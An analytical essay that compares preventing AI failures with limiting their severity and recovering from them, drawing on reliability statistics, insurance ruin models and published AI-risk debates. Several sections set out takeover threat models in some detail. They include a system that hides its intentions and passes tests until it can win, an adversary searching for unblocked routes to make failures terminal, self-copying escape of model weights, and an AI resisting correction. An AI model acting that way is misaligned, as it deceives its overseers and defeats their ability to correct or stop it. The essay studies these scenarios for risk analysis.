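People can rehearse a recovery. Aldmoor can wipe a test copy of its database and time its staff as they restore it, and Bernardi and colleagues suggest that cities hold drills for restarting the power grid. It is much harder to prove that a failure is rare, as a standard statistical result called the rule of three shows.

If a failure has a constant yearly rate r, the survival formula gives a chance of e^(−rn) of seeing none in n years. To be 95% confident that the rate is below r, an observer needs a failure-free record so long that a rate of r would produce it no more than 5% of the time:

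e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn ≈ 3 and n ≈ 3/r

It takes about 3,000 years without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the yearly failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 years. Watching 3,000 similar firms for one year would give the same evidence if their failures were independent, but there is only one humanity to watch. The calculation also assumes constant conditions, but AI developers replace their models every few months.

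Drills produce evidence faster because people can repeat them as often as they like. If Aldmoor restored its database every working day, it would reach 300 restorations in a little over a year. If all of them succeeded, Aldmoor could use the rule of three to conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such restorations fail.

But drills on small failures do not prove that the largest failure is bounded. Aldmoor cannot learn from its 300 restorations what would happen if a thief stole the passwords to both storage companies, because no drill included such a theft. Suppose one real failure in 1,000 is of this kind and would close the firm. Drills that rehearse only ordinary deletions would never include it, and even 300 drills drawn at random from every failure that might happen to Aldmoor would have only a 26% chance of including it.

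Developers can also test preventive safeguards on demand. They can attack their own models thousands of times in a day, although they will miss attacks that nobody has thought of. Severity limits still have one advantage in testing, because a drill can begin with the damage, whereas a test of prevention has to begin with a possible cause. Aldmoor's staff, for example, can delete a database without knowing what would lead an agent to do so.

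For a whole country, it is hard even to define how much resilience is enough. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, tried out a set of resilience indicators on Australia, using public data about cyberattacks and about chemical and biological attacks. They found some gaps, such as weak stockpiling for health emergencies, but could not judge whether Australia was resilient enough because they had no defined standard and no comparable scores for other countries. They also found no cybersecurity index with usable detail. Spending on national resilience may still be wise, but for now a government would struggle to show how much safer it had made the country.

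### Time to correct course

People who survive a failure can find out what went wrong and change something before the next one. Wildavsky thought safety came mostly from this process. In the 1979 letter he compared a ban on error to the gangster film in which a first mistake is also the last. Bernardi and colleagues describe the process as a cycle in which a society identifies a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and measures whether it worked.

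Cars are a hopeful precedent. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a shorter account by one of Bernardi's group, notes that road deaths began to fall around 1970 even as the number of vehicles grew. Crumple zones, seatbelts and airbags made crashes less deadly. However, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving also made some crashes less likely, so the fall in deaths supports adaptation in general rather than limiting severity in particular. It also came only after decades of mass motoring. Many people died during that delay, and a similar delay could be more dangerous with AI, which becomes more powerful every few months, as early cars did not.

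The time available to respond after a survivable failure depends on how fast AI develops and spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt it slowly, which would give institutions many chances to adjust. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this, arguing that advanced AI would spread quickly and that its progress has no strict speed limit. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and more likely so if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

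By November 2026, AI's progress towards self-improvement was one main subject of Kapoor and colleagues' research. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. If that gap closes quickly, the argument from time becomes much weaker.

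Institutions also have to use the time they get. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience requires a government to pass laws, allocate money, coordinate its agencies and warn the people at risk, and they do not think the US federal government is good at these things. Controls on AI companies need fewer people to act, which is one reason they appeal to politicians. Bernardi and colleagues add that societies took decades to act on the known dangers of smoking, and that some harms from AI could become irreversible if they go unchecked even for a short time.

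Competition between countries might provide some of the missing motivation. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) describes the international contest over AI as partly a marathon, in which countries accumulate gains from AI minus losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. On this view, a country that copes well with failures gains an advantage over its rivals. That gives it a selfish reason to pay for its own resilience, but a weaker one to pay for measures that mostly benefit foreigners. In the full report for the research organisation RAND, Jackson identifies useful work for individuals, firms and local governments as well as national ones.

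### Self-insurance and self-protection

In *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972), the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished self-protection, which is spending to make a loss less likely, from self-insurance, which is spending to make it smaller. A burglar alarm is mainly self-protection, while a sprinkler system is self-insurance because it limits the damage from a fire. Neither requires an insurance company. A firm that can buy insurance may need fewer sprinklers, but humanity cannot buy insurance against a global disaster.

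In *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion* (1985), Georges Dionne and Louis Eeckhoudt showed that a more risk-averse person, meaning one who more strongly dislikes uncertainty about the outcome, will always spend more on self-insurance but may spend either more or less on self-protection.

Suppose a firm has £100,000 and faces a 50% chance of losing half of it. For £4,000 it can buy one of two measures. The first cuts the chance of the loss to 40%, and the second cuts the size of the loss to £40,000.

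| Choice | Chance of the loss | Money left if it happens | Money left if it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy nothing | 50% | £50,000 | £100,000 | £75,000 |
| Self-protection | 40% | £46,000 | £96,000 | £76,000 |
| Self-insurance | 50% | £56,000 | £96,000 | £76,000 |

An owner who cares only about the average would be equally happy with either measure, but one who cares only about the worst outcome would buy the self-insurance, which raises that outcome from £50,000 to £56,000, and refuse the self-protection, which lowers it to £46,000. The firm pays for self-protection whether or not it works, so if the loss happens anyway, the firm is worse off than if it had bought nothing. Self-insurance takes money from the good outcome and adds to the bad one, which is what a risk-averse owner wants.

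Real owners fall somewhere between these extremes. When the loss is already unlikely, a moderately cautious owner may well pay extra for both measures. The result also describes only how demand changes with caution, not which measure is the better value. If self-protection were much cheaper, most owners would choose it.

This argument supports limiting the severity of AI failures that a firm or a country can recover from, and it grows stronger the more people fear the worst recoverable outcome. It does not apply to terminal losses. Self-insurance is valuable because someone remains after the loss, with less money and a greater need for it. After human extinction, nobody would remain to benefit from whatever the spending saved, and people who had permanently lost control of their future might be unable to use it.

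A severity limit helps against terminal failure only if it makes some failures recoverable that would otherwise have been terminal. This lowers the probability of a terminal loss, which Ehrlich and Becker call self-protection, and preventing failures does the same. Risk aversion therefore gives no reason to prefer either approach, and the choice again depends on whether f or q is easier to reduce.

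## The case for preventing failures first

Some researchers think that for one kind of AI failure, q is close to 1 and nobody can reliably lower it. That leaves only f to reduce, so they want to prevent every such failure. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the fullest version of this case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, it will kill everyone.

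According to Steven Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares believe people could learn to align a superintelligence by trial and error, as the early aviators learned to fly, if failed attempts killed only the people who made them. But they argue that a failed attempt would kill everyone else too.

### The one-attempt argument

The argument has five steps.

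1. Developers train AI systems instead of writing out their goals, so a superintelligence that they make this way will have goals they did not intend.
2. It will achieve those goals better without humans, who use resources it needs and might build a rival.
3. It will be capable enough to kill everyone and to resist any attempt to change its goals.
4. Developers can therefore test their methods safely only on weaker systems, which would lose if they tried to take over.
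5. The methods then have to work the first time on a system that would win.

Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, is not certain the book is right but thinks even a 1% or 2% chance of everyone dying is far too high. A reader who doubts that a superintelligence would have the wrong goals can still accept that nobody would get another try if it did.

The argument depends mostly on its last step. Many new things work the first time, so having only one attempt is disastrous only if methods that worked on weak systems fail on strong ones. Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to fail because a strong system, unlike a weak one, could gain a great deal by resisting correction.

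People who want to prevent failures first accept that tests on weaker systems teach something. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky complains that critics keep missing this, and says the question is whether people will learn enough. His example is NASA's Mars Observer. NASA understood its hardware far better than AI developers understand their models. It had flown earlier probes, could test parts in vacuum chambers and knew the relevant physics almost perfectly. It still lost contact with the probe three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars, probably because fuel had leaked past a valve and built up over eleven months of weightlessness, which no test on Earth had reproduced.

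Another of his examples shows how a failure can prevent recovery. NASA designed the Viking 1 lander to accept software updates by radio, so that engineers could fix problems after it reached Mars. In November 1982, an update meant to protect the ageing battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. NASA never regained contact, so it could not correct the error.

Yudkowsky concludes that a recovery plan does not remove the one-attempt problem, because the plan itself has to work the first time. Adler says the same of a scheme to detect a misaligned system early and switch it off before it can escape, but is torn, because it seems that such a scheme should add some protection. That doubt is reasonable, since a recovery plan with a 50% chance of working would halve the risk even if it were untested. But nobody could know beforehand whether the chance was 50% or close to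 zero.

### Why an adversary breaks the simple model

The simple model gives each failure the same probability of being terminal, as if severity were random. This assumption is reasonable for many accidents but poor for a system that is looking for a way to defeat recovery.

Suppose there are 20 routes by which a failure could become terminal, and defenders have blocked 18 of them. A failure that takes a route at random has a 10% chance of hitting an open one, and blocking one more route halves that to 5%. A capable adversary would search until it found an open route, so q, the chance that a failure becomes terminal, is close to 1 whether one or two routes are open. Against such an adversary, defenders gain almost nothing until they block the last route, and they have to know that there are only 20.

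An adversary can also choose when to act. Yudkowsky points out that lending people ten dollars doesn't show whether they can be trusted with a billion, because they can tell which sum is worth stealing. Tests of AI systems can fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system is biding its time and will behave perfectly until it is strong enough to win. A system with good goals would also behave perfectly, so even if this system passed a thousand tests, the chance that it is biding its time would still be 10%.

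Past failures are misleading for the same reason. If a society had survived 100 failures of random severity, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that q, the chance of not surviving a failure, was below 3%. But if those failures were accidents, or came from systems too weak to win, they are weak evidence about a system that waits to act until it can win.

None of this applies to failures without an adversary. The agent that deleted Brackwell's database was not trying to stop anyone from restoring it. The argument for prevention is therefore much stronger against a hostile superintelligence than against ordinary accidents. Human attackers fall in between, because they also look for weak points but are no cleverer than the people defending against them.

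### Three sources of irreversibility

An AI failure could be irreversible because it kills everyone, because someone or something seizes power and keeps it, or because it releases something that nobody can take back. These failures require different kinds of prevention.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis from October 2026, traces how a failure might spread and which barriers would have to fail at each stage. Its formula separates the chance of a catastrophe from the chance of recovering afterwards, and counts three outcomes as permanent loss: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and humanity losing its influence for good. The analysis treats extinction separately, and argues that people must prevent it, because survivors might rebuild a civilisation or regain their influence but nobody can undo extinction.

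Humanity also has to avoid all three endings. The analysis contains no estimates, but if, for example, the chance of avoiding each one were 95%, the chance of avoiding all three would be between 85% and 95%, depending on how much they overlapped.

However, extinction can be prevented by limiting a catastrophe's severity, as a shelter would if it kept a viable population alive through an engineered pandemic. The analysis notes that people live in many places and depend on infrastructure to different degrees, so a process that wrecked the world's institutions would need a further way to kill all the survivors. Extinction has to be prevented before the catastrophe only if the catastrophe would leave no chance to protect anyone, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect with a superintelligence.

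A lasting seizure of power could leave people alive and even prosperous. The new rulers might be AI systems, or people whose AI systems obey them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* calls the loss of influence permanent only if there is no realistic way left to restore it, and warns that failing to recover by some date does not prove that the loss is permanent. Dictatorships have fallen after decades, often because soldiers or officials stopped obeying. A ruler who relied on AI systems instead might not have that weakness, but this is speculation.

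People also disagree about how much power humanity could lose and still count as surviving. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne do not count an AI takeover of political control as an existential disaster if it leaves people considerable personal freedom. Under the definition of a recoverable failure used here, such a takeover would be terminal if people could never regain control, because they could no longer correct course.

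A model can be released when its developers publish its weights, thieves steal them, or the model copies itself onto other computers. Once enough copies exist, the release is irreversible, but it need not lead to extinction. Adler expects nobody could unplug a superintelligence that had spread across the internet. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist Adler quotes, agrees that an AI system will probably escape and spread like a virus at some point, but doubts it could do enough damage to cause extinction.

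Even a release that does little harm at first can permanently raise f. If it added 0.1 percentage points to the yearly hazard rate, it would lower the chance of surviving the next century by about a tenth, unless defences improved. A release could raise the hazard rate without any AI system turning against people. Michael Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that the basic danger is the power that superintelligence would give people, including easier ways to make dangerous technologies. Aligning a model does not solve this problem if someone can copy it and remove its safeguards, or learn from it how to make a weapon.

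Prevention here means guarding the model's weights before anyone steals them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for the leading developers to secure their whole development environment against both outsiders and their own staff. Such security is very valuable until the weights are stolen, after which it helps very little.

### What prevention would require

If a dangerous system allows no second attempt, governments have to act before it exists. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty between many countries that would restrict research towards superintelligence. It would require monitoring of the most powerful AI chips and limit the publication of research that makes training more efficient. They regard this as a first step and hope that people will eventually build superintelligence, after learning how to direct its goals.

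*We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, argued in September 2026 that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of the most advanced models. Under this law, the government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

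Both measures partly fit the one-attempt argument. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic had asked for a government power to block or deter the deployment of dangerous models. A power over training would let the government act earlier, which matters because a model could escape from its developer or sabotage the developer's research before anyone else used it. The waiting period gives researchers time to examine each model before it shapes its successor. But a model that could hide its intentions might pass 90 days of tests as easily as 14.

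Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own models. Amodei said the wait could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026). Michael Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) reports that the company has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

Amodei opposes a general pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first or the world to lose AI's benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He thinks the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, and that good choices can make it very small, though never zero.

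The mathematician Olle Häggström wants much stronger limits. He had compared the race to superintelligence to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei offering to slow to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he changes Amodei's offer to 85 and repeats that the driver has to stop. Assuming that self-improving AI would need six more generations of models to become extremely capable, he calculates that a 14-day wait for each generation would add only 12 weeks, while the waits Amodei wants the law to require would add 12 to 18 months.

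Whether to slow AI development or stop it depends on the source of the danger. If the risk comes mainly from haste, each month of delay helps. But if development leads to disaster past a certain point, slowing down helps only if developers use the extra time to find out where that point is.

For now, the United States has neither policy. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) says federal legislation is largely stalled, but that this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, even if the White House resists.

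### Will there be only one attempt?

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who was working on alignment at OpenAI, disputes the sharp line between "before" and "after". In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (Barak, 2025), he argues that AI abilities have grown quickly but continuously, and that different skills pass the human level at different times. If humanity fails, he writes, it will have "had many shots and missed them all". He expects people to see failures of increasing size long before any system can kill everyone, and to be able to correct their methods with help from improving AI systems.

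There is evidence for the first part of this. Capabilities have grown fairly smoothly across many generations of models, and developers have learned from each generation's failures. The claim that people would notice hostile intentions in time rests on argument, and nobody has yet been able to test it on a system that could take over.

In the discussion under the essay, Yudkowsky replied that gradual change does not remove the gap between failures people can learn from and a failure that kills them. However slowly people cross that gap, their methods still have to work once a failure would be fatal.

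Testing would be very informative if a hostile system gave itself away even occasionally. Barak finds it implausible that AI systems would hide their aims perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. Suppose the system with a 10% chance of biding its time would, if it were doing so, give itself away in 1% of tests. After 300 clean tests, that chance falls to about 0.5%.

But the rate may not stay at 1%. Another participant in the discussion imagined that systems above some level of ability can hide their scheming reliably, while taking over requires a much higher level. Researchers could then study only the clumsy schemers below the first level, but the methods they developed would have to work on systems far above it. However, a system might try to take over with only a 10% chance of success if it expected a more powerful rival to replace it, and a failed attempt would warn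 everyone.

Some of Yudkowsky's critics accept that there will be critical attempts but disagree with him about how much preparation helps. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher quoted in a comment on *Irretrievability*, expects people to learn a lot from experiments and trial and error. The researcher Sam Marks thinks there is some probability of irrecoverable catastrophe at each level of AI capability, and that work with weaker systems can lower it substantially. He thinks the disagreement is quantitative and that stories of space probes and wars cannot settle it. Barak similarly complains that the book's examples include nuclear reactors and spacecraft that failed but leave out all those that worked.

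### Could a hostile system win?

A takeover also requires more than intelligence. According to Lawfare's review, Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves open whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, how hard alignment is, and what will happen before the first superhuman system.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets out what a system would need besides intelligence. It might need computing power, money, access to tools and infrastructure, authority to act, or help from people and other systems. People can restrict each of these, for example by requiring approval before irreversible actions, or by keeping essential services running without AI so that they can switch it off without losing those services. In the example of the 20 routes, this means trying to block all of them. If that worked, it would lower q even against an adversary.

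Some evidence supports this reply for today's systems, since operators can and do disconnect models that run on computers they control. But according to the same analysis, switching off one system may not stop a process involving many others, and it cannot undo what people have already done with the system's output. Even a system that produces only text can influence its readers. There are arguments on both sides about whether restrictions would hold against a system much more capable than the people who designed them.

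### Prevention also gets a first test

Prevention can also fail the first time. Yudkowsky's example, one of many in history, is the Maginot Line, a chain of forts France built to stop a sudden German invasion. In 1940 the German army came through the Ardennes forest, where the French had expected the trees and their aircraft to slow it down, and France fell within weeks. France regained its independence four years later because its allies were still fighting. If the defences of humanity as a whole failed, there would be no allies left to help.

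Cappelen and colleagues examine four ways humanity might survive: science never produces extremely powerful AI, the world bans it, such systems have goals that spare humanity, or people reliably detect and disable the ones that don't. A ban would have to last for thousands of years, even though every country and company could gain by breaking it and the line between permitted and forbidden systems would be blurred. Detection would have to become more reliable as the systems became more powerful.

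Their case against relying on a ban is theoretical, since nobody has tried one. It is still a serious problem for anyone who would put all their resources into prevention, because a single successful secret project could undo a treaty that had worked for a century. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that people who favour a ban should be ready to use AI accidents to win support for one. If governments will agree to a ban only after a frightening accident, prevention may depend on making sure they can survive it.

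## Whether recoverable failures add up to an unrecoverable one

A society can recover from every failure it suffers and still end up too weak to survive the next one. The simple model rules this out because it gives each failure the same chance of being terminal, whatever has happened before. Suppose instead that the society has a reserve it can use to absorb losses, such as money, spare equipment, food stocks, trained staff and public trust. Failures deplete the reserve and recovery rebuilds it. The society is ruined if its losses ever exceed what remains in the reserve.

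Insurers have studied this problem for more than a century. Premiums come in steadily, claims arrive at random, and the insurer wants to know how likely a run of claims is to exhaust its capital. In the standard model, called the Cramér–Lundberg model, the insurer starts with a reserve u, random losses have an average size m, and income exceeds average yearly losses by a fraction k.

If k is zero or negative, ruin is certain eventually, however large the reserve. If k is positive, there is some chance that ruin never comes. Jordanova and Stehlík (2018), in *On multivariate modifications of Cramer Lundberg risk model with constant intensities*, give the formula for losses that follow an exponential distribution, in which small losses are common and very large ones are extremely rare:

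P(ruin) = [1/(1 + k)] × e^(−ku/[(1 + k)m])

The first factor is the chance of ruin for a society that starts with no reserve. The second shows how quickly a larger reserve lowers that chance.

If a society has one failure a year, an average loss of 1 per failure, a reserve of 10 and a recovery income of 1.2 a year, then k is 0.2. A single failure has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of wiping out the full reserve. But the chance of eventual ruin is about 16%, because several losses can arrive faster than the society rebuilds. When ruin happens, it takes 47 years on average.

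Suppose the society halves either the frequency or the severity of its failures and keeps its recovery income at 1.2. Either change lowers average losses to 0.5 a year and raises k to 1.4. Halving the frequency lowers the chance of ruin to about 0.12%, while halving the severity lowers it to about 0.0004%, more than 300 times less. Both changes improve the balance between income and losses, but with milder failures the reserve of 10 also covers twenty average losses instead of ten. Many small losses are therefore safer than a few large ones with the same total.

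This is a stronger argument for limiting severity than anything in the simple model, where reducing frequency works equally well. It becomes even stronger if the society spends less on recovery as failures become rarer. *Rate of Convergence of the Probability of Ruin in the Cramér-Lundberg Model* (2019) points out that, for a fixed k, the chance of eventual ruin does not depend on how often losses arrive. If the society in the example halved the frequency of its failures and then cut its recovery income until k was back at 0.2, its chance of ruin would return to 16%, although ruin would take twice as long to arrive. If it halved severity instead and made the same cut in income, the chance would still be only 3%. Such cuts are tempting because a government that has gone ten years without a serious failure may struggle to defend its budget for emergency supplies.

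### A reserve with a ceiling

A society that survives forever in this model does so by accumulating an unlimited reserve. Hernández and Junca (2014), in *Optimal dividend payments under a time of ruin constraint*, call the equivalent for an insurer "quite unrealistic in practice". Real insurers pay some of their surplus to shareholders, and an insurer that maximises its dividends is certain to be ruined eventually. Societies' reserves are limited too, because vaccines expire, warehouses fill up, and voters want to spend the money on something else.

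If the reserve has a ceiling, a run of losses long enough to exhaust it will eventually occur under permanent exposure, but the time this takes can vary widely. The last column below uses the same example with a reserve that starts at its ceiling of 10.

| Change | Chance of ruin if the reserve can grow forever | Average time to ruin if it cannot exceed 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 106 years |
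| Half as many failures | 0.12% | About 2,000 years |
| Failures half as severe | 0.0004% | About 340,000 years |

The society with no changes lasts 106 years on average. It would last about 22,000 if its reserve were full again before every failure, but some failures arrive while it is still rebuilding. A society that tested its defences only when they were fully stocked could therefore be badly overconfident.

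Raising the ceiling helps too. With a ceiling of 20, the society would last about 870 years on average, even if its failures were no rarer or milder.

### When one loss dwarfs the rest

The advantage of limiting severity depends heavily on the assumption that losses follow an exponential distribution. Some kinds of loss are heavy-tailed, so extreme losses are still rare but much less rare than under an exponential distribution, and a single one can exceed all the others combined. According to *Essays on regular variations in classical and free setup* (2011), ruin in such cases comes from one huge shock rather than a build-up of small ones.

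Suppose the average loss is still 1, but doubling the size of an already large loss makes it only about four times rarer. About one failure in 120 now causes a loss above 10, compared with one in 22,000 before. Even with a reserve of 1,000, the society has about a 0.5% chance of eventual ruin, according to an approximation Jordanova and Stehlík give for large reserves. Halving the frequency of failures lowers that to about 0.07%, and halving every loss lowers it to about 0.04%, so limiting severity is still better, but by a factor of about two rather than 300.

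Halving every loss is also harder than halving the typical one. A measure that made ordinary failures milder but not the rare giant ones would barely change the chance of ruin here. To get the full benefit, the society would need to cap its largest losses. If extreme losses were likely enough to make the average loss infinite, no income could exceed that average and ruin would be certain.

Cyberattacks are the closest thing to AI failures for which there are many figures, but estimates of the average loss conflict. Some find that it is infinite. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022), which analysed complaints to France's Gendarmerie, found heavy tails but a finite average. This is only moderately reassuring, because complaints to one police force may not include the largest attacks.

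*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of how to insure AI agents, finds that AI incidents per unit of use seem to be falling but that the largest losses are rising, apparently because people are giving AI more consequential work. The study forecasts larger losses in 2026, partly because lawsuits over deaths are increasing. According to the study, losses from AI agents could become heavy-tailed if little is done about extreme risks. Insurers would then struggle to spread the risk by selling more policies, because each new policy could add more catastrophe exposure than its premium would cover.

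These early signs come from losses that courts and insurers can count, and they are not evidence about the largest failure a country or humanity might face. But they suggest that a falling rate of incidents is poor reassurance if the worst ones are getting larger.

### Failures that damage recovery itself

So far the society's recovery income has stayed the same however many failures it has suffered. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) suggests that AI failures could also weaken the ability to recover. She contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with an accumulative one, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society, even if it partly recovers along the way, until a further shock causes a collapse it cannot recover from.

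The process begins with a local disturbance, such as an error in one AI system that other systems rely on. It spreads through the links between the economy, politics and the military, and disturbances from different sources make each other worse. As damage builds up, society becomes less able to correct itself. Past some threshold, a shock it could once have absorbed makes it collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. By then, AI-generated fakes have made it nearly impossible to agree on basic facts, criminals can reach critical systems through insecure household devices, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and few people trust their government. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and distrust makes it harder to restore order.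 Countries overwhelmed by their own crises cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The story is a thought experiment and gives no probabilities. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that many civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks can spread quickly, but not that the damage would be permanent. Most economies had recovered from its initial shock within a few years. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that it is uncertain how the feedback loops would interact, and calls for simulations to test the idea.

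The case for limiting severity first is weaker if some damage is permanent. Suppose each failure in the earlier example permanently lowers recovery income by 1%. After 19 failures, or about 19 years, income no longer covers average losses, and ruin is then certain even if the reserve has no ceiling. Halving the frequency of failures delays that point to about year 175. Halving their severity does the same if it also halves the permanent damage per failure. But some damage may depend less on a failure's size than on the fact that it happened, as when people stop trusting a hospital after any serious error. In that case, halving severity delays the point only to about year 88.

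The 1% figure is made up, and real societies can rebuild trust and train new staff. Still, a society that relies on surviving its failures needs to know whether it is fully recovering from them. Kasirzadeh recommends a network of bodies that would each monitor one sector and share data on emerging patterns, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. These bodies could check whether each recovery takes longer than the last.

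### Losing the ability to recover without a failure

A society could also lose its reserve without any failures. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their future through a long series of changes that each seem sensible at the time, even if no AI system malfunctions or seizes power.

They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. A less visible reason is that these systems need people. Labour receives about 60% of US GDP, a share that has been stable for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI did most of the work better or more cheaply, businesses and governments would need people less and have less reason to look after them.

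This could happen in one way if people lose skills before AI replaces them. If a firm expects AI to take over a task soon, it has little reason to train staff to do it, and students have little reason to learn it. The resulting shortage of skilled people gives firms another reason to use AI. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment".

Staff at Aldmoor, the booking firm, restored its deleted database in an afternoon. If they had left all such work to AI agents for the previous five years, they might not have been able to restore it, and the deletion might have closed the firm, even if the agents had never made a mistake before.

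Dependence could change governments too. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future government funded by taxes on AI profits with today's "rentier states", which are funded largely by oil or other resources and tend to be less answerable to their citizens.

People also may not be able to use one institution to repair another. Companies that gain from replacing workers can spend some of the profits on lobbying and advertising. A government could solve the economic problem by supporting people who lose their jobs, but this would worsen a political problem, because those people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on their taxes.

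The result could be hard to recognise as a disaster. In the milder version, the economy grows, crime falls and people live comfortably while gradually losing their say in what happens. In the worse version, they can no longer afford land, energy or even food, because AI systems make more profitable use of the same resources. Even in the milder version, society could keep its essential functions for a long time and still lose its ability to correct course, which would make the outcome unrecoverable. Neither incident counts nor drills that test only whether services can be restored would reveal this loss.

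In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) treats this kind of overdependence as an accidental loss of control. People might lose survival skills or control over infrastructure, or become unable to agree to switch the systems off. He therefore wants to judge a recovery by its speed and by whether it preserves people's future options and continuity of government.

The argument for gradual disempowerment is plausible but mostly theoretical. The stable labour share shows that economies still need people after earlier waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, while AI may compete with people at nearly all mental work. They suggest tracking AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. If both rose quickly while labour's share fell, their case would be much stronger.

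Another weak point is the assumption that AI keeps advancing while everything else deteriorates. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies this assumption in gradual accounts of AI risk, including those of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues. The assumption is doubtful in Kasirzadeh's story, because a society with failing power grids and markets might not be able to keep building and running data centres. It is easier to accept in the milder version of gradual disempowerment, where the economy is booming.

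If the argument is right, neither preventing accidents nor containing them would be enough. People would also have to keep practising skills they seldom need and retain some real power over institutions that could run without them. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures such as strengthening human control over key institutions, but say that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

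### A second catastrophe before recovery from the first

Failures can also combine when they happen close together. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue that two global catastrophes in quick succession might cause extinction even if humanity could have survived either alone, because the first could disable the defences against the second.

Their example is the deadliest accident in aviation history, the collision of two airliners on a runway in Tenerife in 1977. A terrorist attack at another airport had forced planes to divert there. The diverted planes crowded the airport so badly that aircraft could not use the separate taxiing and take-off routes that would normally have kept them apart. The attack contributed to the collision indirectly, by removing this safeguard.

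Some AI failures could weaken our response to other disasters. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals would make an epidemic more deadly, and a scandal over faked government warnings might lead people to ignore a real one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also warn against storing the plan for a power cut only on computers.

The danger of overlapping failures is some reason to favor prevention. Suppose that serious failures happen once every five years on average and that each recovery takes two years. About a third of failures are then followed by another before recovery is complete, so overlaps happen about once every 15 years. Halving the recovery time would reduce this to about once every 28 years, while halving the frequency of failures instead would reduce it to about once every 55 years. Reducing the frequency has a larger effect because there are fewer first failures and each is less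 likely to be followed by another before recovery is complete.

This calculation treats the failures as independent. If an attacker waits until a country is already in trouble, or if the first failure causes the second, overlaps will be more common and faster recovery may be worth more.

The defences can also weaken without a catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point to growing specialisation and global interdependence, which may make it harder for any one place to manage alone. In a smaller disaster, this interdependence could do harm or good, because trade also lets an undamaged region help a damaged one. It is more worrying in a global disaster, when there may be no region with anything to spare.

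### Could civilisation recover from a collapse?

The largest recoverable failure would be a collapse of civilisation that left survivors who could rebuild. The best way to divide effort between prevention and recovery depends heavily on whether they would succeed.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe how a collapse could lead to extinction long afterwards. A nuclear war might destroy so much that humanity never regained its technology, or regained it only in a more fragile form. Hundreds or thousands of years later, another disaster that an advanced civilisation could easily have avoided might kill everyone. They call the likelihood of such a permanent loss "an open and important question".

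There are reasons to be hopeful. People live almost everywhere, some groups go months without outside contact, and some have several years' worth of stored food. Survivors would also have tools, books and scrap metal, and would know that electricity and vaccines are possible. But people have already dug up much of the coal and ore that was easiest to reach. Much technical knowledge is useful only to specialists who depend on many other specialists, and a small group of survivors might include few of them.

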